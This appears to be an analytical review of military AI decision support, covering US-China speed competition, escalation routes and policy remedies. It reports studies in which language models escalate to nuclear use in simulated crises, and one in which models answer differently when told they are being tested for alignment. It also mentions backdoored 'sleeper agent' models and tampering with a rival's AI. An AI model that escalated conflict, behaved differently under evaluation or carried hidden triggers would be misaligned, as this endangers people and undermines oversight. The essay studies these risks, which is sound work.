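American planners mainly want AI to overcome separate networks and slow procedures. The PLA has an additional problem because its leaders distrust their own officers. It uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces and handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA sees decision support partly as a way to compensate for these weaknesses. A ranked list of plans saves an American staff time, while a Chinese headquarters may use the list to replace judgment it doesn't believe its officers have. But officers who lack that judgment are also less likely to catch the software's errors. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College similarly says that success depends on the quality of the users.

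The two countries also have different data. Hegseth considers U.S. records from two decades of military and intelligence operations an advantage that no other military can copy. PLA researchers complain that they have too little real-world data and propose supplementing it with simulations. The American advantage may be smaller than it sounds, since much of that data came from fighting insurgents and would be of little use in predicting a naval war over Taiwan.

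The likeness between the two countries is most often overstated when it comes to command structure. Chinese leaders prefer centralised control, and The Economist's *How AI is changing warfare* (2024) notes that this could hinder AI decision support. That preference could also make the technology more attractive, if software let a central headquarters direct more units in detail. American doctrine favours letting junior commanders decide, although Friedman thinks the real chain of command remains highly centralised. So an American and a Chinese officer who both promise a shorter OODA loop may have different decision-makers in mind.

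### Why each side speeds up

Even so, each country gives the other a reason to go faster. This is an example of what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applies the idea to the speed of military decisions. In 2016, Bob Work asked how the United States should respond if its rivals' machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad".

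As an invented example, suppose a side gains 2 points if it is faster than its opponent and loses 2 if it is slower. A side that speeds up also loses 1 point, because its leaders have less time to think.

| | China keeps its pace | China speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| United States keeps its pace | US 0, China 0 | US −2, China +1 |
| United States speeds up | US +1, China −2 | US −1, China −1 |

The United States does better by speeding up whether China keeps its pace (+1 instead of 0) or speeds up too (−1 instead of −2). China faces the same choice, so both speed up and end at −1, although both would have been better off at 0. More generally, if the advantage is worth *g* and the harm from lost thinking time is *c*, each side speeds up whenever *g* is greater than *c*, and this leaves both worse off whenever *c* is greater than zero.

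The argument assumes that being faster helps enough to justify speeding up. If it were worth only half a point, a side that sped up alone would lose half a point overall, and neither side would have reason to do it. This could easily be true in some kinds of war. Researchers at the PLA's logistics university argue that the speed of supply is a critical bottleneck, and a commander gains little from deciding in a minute to fire missiles that will take days to arrive.

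It also assumes that faster software leaves less time to think, which isn't necessarily true. If a staff can prepare its options in two hours instead of twelve and the deadline stays the same, the commander gains ten hours for thought. In that case *c* is negative and both sides benefit. The harm arises when a side uses the saved time to act sooner, because its opponent must then respond sooner too.

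The two sides may also value these things differently. A leadership that distrusts its officers may not much mind giving them less time to think. Real governments also choose repeatedly, so each could in principle reward the other's restraint, but only if it could see that restraint. AI systems are harder to count than ships, and Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security told a congressional commission in 2024 that China's military uses of AI remain "shrouded in secrecy". The table also leaves out the option of slowing the opponent down. Wang and colleagues expect the PLA's competitors to consider speeding up their own kill chains and also deceiving or disrupting the PLA's. Systems destruction is a Chinese plan to do the same to the United States.

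### Whether this is an arms race

Scharre objects to calling the contest an arms race because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and military spending on it is too small to qualify. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two comparable rivals to each raise military spending by more than 10 percent a year, when 4 or 5 percent is usual. One estimate put American spending on defence AI research at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget.

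The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025) cites an estimate that worldwide military AI spending has since grown, doubling from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023, and is expected to reach $38.8 billion by 2028. These figures must cover a narrower category of spending than Scharre's, since the world total for 2022 is below his American figure for 2020. Scharre is still right by Wallace's test, which concerns whole military budgets. Raising the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5 to 10 percent would take an extra $35 billion in a single year, nearly as much as the forecast for military AI spending worldwide in 2028.

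But the payoff table does not depend on spending. Software can shorten a decision cycle cheaply, and many of the PLA's requests were for small sums. Scharre accepts this when he describes an "arms race in speed", a phrase he borrows from biologists, who use it for predators and prey that evolve to outrun each other without either getting ahead.

Scharre's practical concern is that talk of a race encourages people to skip tests. He gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft whose developers were under schedule pressure and carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 American service members. No foreign rival set that schedule, so a funding deadline can evidently do the same harm, and a sense of racing adds to the pressure. In 2021 Scharre advised governments to avoid claims of an "AI arms race". Hegseth's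 strategy uses almost the same phrase, and he wants officials to remove "blockers" in areas including test and evaluation.

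## Whether the search for certainty creates new uncertainty

When rivals press each other to decide faster, both have less time to notice that their software is wrong. Hoffman and Kim's CSET brief is about what could follow. Their argument has four premises:

1. Leaders adopt AI to reduce uncertainty.
2. AI systems can always fail unexpectedly, and fixing one weakness may worsen another.
3. These failures can reach the people who make decisions in a crisis.
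4. Strategic pressure and human factors can then turn a technical failure into escalation.

Hoffman and Kim's "core dilemma" is that using AI to reduce uncertainty adds doubt about the AI itself. Total uncertainty doesn't necessarily go up, since a good system may still leave a leader much better informed.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the new uncertainty can matter. Suppose that in a tense week the chance of an enemy attack is 1 in 100. A warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of weeks without one. If the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is

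(0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 91 percent.

Now suppose leaders think there is a 1 in 10 chance that someone has tampered with the system, and that tampering would raise its false-alarm rate to 10 percent. The average false-alarm rate is then about 1.1 percent, and the chance that the attack is real falls to 48 percent. Leaders still learn something from the alarm, but a fairly small suspicion about the software is enough to remove their near-certainty.

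### Three routes to escalation

*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a June 2025 paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), credits Hoffman and Kim for its definitions of three kinds of escalation. Accidental escalation results from a mistaken or unauthorised action. Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts on purpose but doesn't expect its action to escalate the conflict, probably because it doesn't realise it has crossed a rival's threshold. Deliberate escalation happens when a state intends to escalate. Hoffman and Kim link each kind to a different problem with AI. The crises below are invented examples.

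Attacks that use AI, or interfere with an enemy's AI, could cause accidental escalation if they have unforeseen effects. Suppose a navy tries to hide a patrol by feeding false data to the software that a rival's coastal battery uses to classify ships. The software instead classifies a passing destroyer as an attacker, and the battery, which its crew has left in automatic mode, fires, though neither government wanted to sink a ship. The same operation could also cause inadvertent escalation if the rival discovered the tampering and took it for the start of an invasion. SIPRI gives a similar example, in which a cyberattack on a satellite system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces looks like an attack on the nuclear deterrent.

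Bad information could cause inadvertent escalation. Suppose a country moves its missile launchers out of their bases to protect them. Its rival's software, trained mostly on peacetime exercises, classifies the move as preparation to fire. The rival's leaders order what they consider a limited conventional strike on a few launchers, without knowing that some carry nuclear warheads. Hoffman and Kim blame such errors on systems that are insecure, poorly trained or applied to the wrong problem. In their memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of one security risk, "sleeper agents", which are models that behave normally in testing but turn against their operators when a particular trigger appears.

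A government might escalate deliberately after discovering that someone has compromised one of its AI systems. Suppose it learns that a rival has tampered with the software that directs its mobile missiles, and its engineers can't tell what else the rival has reached. War looks close, and the leaders fear that the missiles may be useless in a week, so they fire them now. This could happen even if the software had never made an error, or if the report of tampering were false.

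This last route complicates one of Hoffman and Kim's remedies, which is to build in safeguards that detect a compromise. Detecting a compromise is still better than missing it, but a military also needs a backup that doesn't depend on the compromised system, because without one the discovery could itself push leaders towards war.

### Whether failures reach the top

The third premise has become easier to accept since 2023. *Computer says, "war"?* (2026) argues that AI systems are already beginning to influence whether states go to war. They can do so without recommending anything. SIPRI distinguishes between software that describes a situation, software that predicts what will happen and software that recommends what to do, and warns that even a descriptive display may lead a decision-maker to an escalatory conclusion through its layout or wording.

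A false warning would be more dangerous in the United States or Russia than in China or India. The United States and Russia can launch nuclear missiles within minutes of a warning, and in both countries one leader can order a strike alone. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which would allow more time to discover the error, and China may require a collective decision.

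### Compared with what?

One objection to the second premise is that people and older machines fail too. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the system used no machine learning. He adds that tired, angry or undertrained people make fatal mistakes in war and that algorithms might prevent some of them. A fair assessment would therefore compare decisions made with AI to decisions made without it.

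A comparison of software with people also has to include how people change when a machine helps them. Horowitz cites a study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people did a monitoring task either alone or with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those working alone did better. The others missed events that the aid had not flagged, and followed its advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it. So software can be right more often than a person and still make the person's decisions worse.

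AI errors may also be harder to estimate in advance. Developers don't have a large set of data from real nuclear attacks to train a warning system on, so they have to use simulations and cannot be sure of the error rate in a real attack. And if ten headquarters use the same model, all ten may make the same mistake at once. These problems don't show that AI makes decisions worse overall, and Hoffman and Kim don't claim that it does.

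### Whether caution or better information would help

Leaders who know about these risks may be careful. Horowitz observes that militaries want their systems to work, test them strictly and dislike giving up control over escalation. A government that knew the software might fail would seem to have little reason to fully automate its nuclear warning system.

But Horowitz also explains why caution may come too late. People often trust a new technology too much, then too little after it disappoints them, and only later about the right amount. The period of too much trust is the most dangerous, but too little trust is also risky because leaders may ignore a good system that has correctly identified a false alarm. A government that is sure its nuclear forces would survive a first strike has little reason to gamble on unreliable AI, while North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted. Horowitz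 presents this as theory, since there is almost no evidence yet on AI in nuclear forces. Caution also does little to help when leaders discover that a system has been compromised, which could alarm careful leaders more than careless ones.

A more ambitious objection is that AI could make crises safer, because detecting a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggests that AI could also challenge leaders' assumptions, although it might instead worsen groupthink.

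CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* (2024) provides some evidence from two crisis games held in 2023. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, led Green State, which was defending an ally against Purple State, a nuclear rival. The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups. One knew about Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple was using it. Everything else was the same, and Purple escalated according to a script.

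The groups did not differ significantly in the overall severity of their first response or in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. The organisers conclude that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. The games don't quite test this, because only the players' knowledge of a rival's AI varied, and nobody's AI failed. With 29 players, the games could also have missed a moderate effect.

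In the third round, after Purple had launched widespread conventional strikes, players who did not know how Purple was using AI chose a significantly more aggressive conventional response, partly to make up for what they didn't know. This is some evidence for the uncertainty dilemma, and it extends the dilemma beyond uncertainty about one's own AI, because uncertainty about an opponent's AI can also be dangerous.

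### Language models in simulated crises

Two studies that cite the brief tested language models, the technology behind chatbots. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, gave five models control of imaginary countries. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each ran a country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation, and ran each model ten times in each of three starting scenarios: neutral, an invasion and a cyberattack.

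All five models escalated at first, sometimes in sudden jumps, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, but about 7 percent of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear. That version had no safety training. Rivera and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. The models date from 2023 and are long out of date.

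In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the neutral scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B, to see whether ordinary users could restrain it. They ran each version ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Much less randomness in the model's answers | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh aims against unintended reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
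| Instruction to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They chose Mistral as a hard test because they expected it to escalate faster than the models in the earlier study. But Mistral's starting score of 6.37 is lower than the 9.78 that Rivera and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in the same scenario, so the test may have been easier than they intended. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. They acknowledge that a lower score is not always better, because a country under attack may have good reason to escalate.

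If a short instruction can make a model less aggressive, other small changes in wording may also affect its behavior. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that this was a test of their alignment with human values. Reassuring results from such tests may therefore be weak evidence of how the same model would behave in use.

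Newer models still escalate in some simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in between 64 and 86 percent of its games, and none ever made a concession. Payne also programmed occasional accidents, which replaced a model's choice with a more extreme action without telling the opponent it was an accident. GPT-5.2 started an all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident raised an already extreme choice to the top of the escalation scale. The games illustrate accidental escalation well, but they don't measure how often real accidents would happen.

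All these models acted as leaders, so the games are weak evidence of how a model would affect a leader it advised. A simulated leader's choice takes effect at once, whereas a real leader can reject advice, ask for other options or wait. The models also respond to one another for many turns and nobody interrupts them, so an early misjudgment can grow. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that models will not make every decision alone in real life.

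In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the advisory role by asking eight models to recommend an action to a named country. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. These models answered single multiple-choice questions, whereas Payne's played long games, many with deadlines, so the low rate of nuclear use doesn't prove that models are safer as advisers than as simulated leaders.

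The inconsistency of the answers may matter more. When the researchers asked a model the same question five times, all five answers matched on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce different advice.

Rivera and colleagues warn that people may come to approve a model's advice with little thought, which would in practice leave the decisions to the model. Researchers could test how often this happens by putting experienced people through the same crisis with and without a model's advice and comparing their decisions. The cause of the escalation is also unsettled. Rivera and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from a scholarly literature that focuses on how wars escalate, but League and Dawson (2026), in *Where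 Does AI Escalation Come From?*, say nobody knows.

### What has become of the remedies

Hoffman and Kim propose three measures for militaries to apply to their own systems and three to reassure other countries, which they hope would encourage China to take similar precautions. By late 2026 governments had acted on some of these measures, mostly in general terms. The brief was one of many works recommending such steps.

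The first measure is to define the properties AI systems must have before leaders use them, such as confidence metrics and safeguards against tampering. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing before the framework is ready.

Limits on the use of AI have gone furthest with nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying terms, that humans will make any decision to use them, according to Jensen and colleagues, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on this in November 2024. But a leader could keep that promise and still base the decision on an AI's guess about an adversary's intent, which Hoffman and Kim single out as a matter for human judgment.

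There is less evidence that senior leaders take part in testing. The DASH experiments involved operators, and in 2026 Horowitz was still recommending that senior policymakers learn what algorithms can and cannot do. A leader who first sees a system's errors during a crisis will have trouble recognising them.

Sixty countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, a month before the brief. Both the declaration and the draft text of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons mention automation bias, according to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. Declaring shared principles is much easier than disclosing how a particular system and its safeguards work. Shared technical work is also difficult because it could help a rival build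 more effective systems. Horowitz suggests sharing methods that improve safety without improving capability, but says it is unclear how this would work. Horowitz also proposes an agreement to share information about autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, so that an accident is less likely to look like an attack.

American policy still has a gap where the brief's concerns are greatest, because Directive 3000.09 does not cover decision-support software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend it to such software. They want a named person accountable for each engagement, people to review every AI-generated target at every stage, and systems to keep readable records of their reasoning. These reviews would take up some of the time that AI is supposed to save. They would also leave some of the danger unaddressed, because software that wrongly indicates to a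 president that a rival is preparing for war may never produce a target to review.

Efforts to limit attacks on other countries' AI seem to have made the least progress. CSIS recommends norms and treaties on attacks against the software that nuclear rivals use to process information and make decisions. But in its own games, players who knew about Purple's AI wanted to attack the decision software to slow the crisis down. Others worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms giving advice based on old information. A promise of restraint would also be hard to verify, because tampering works best when the victim doesn't know about it.
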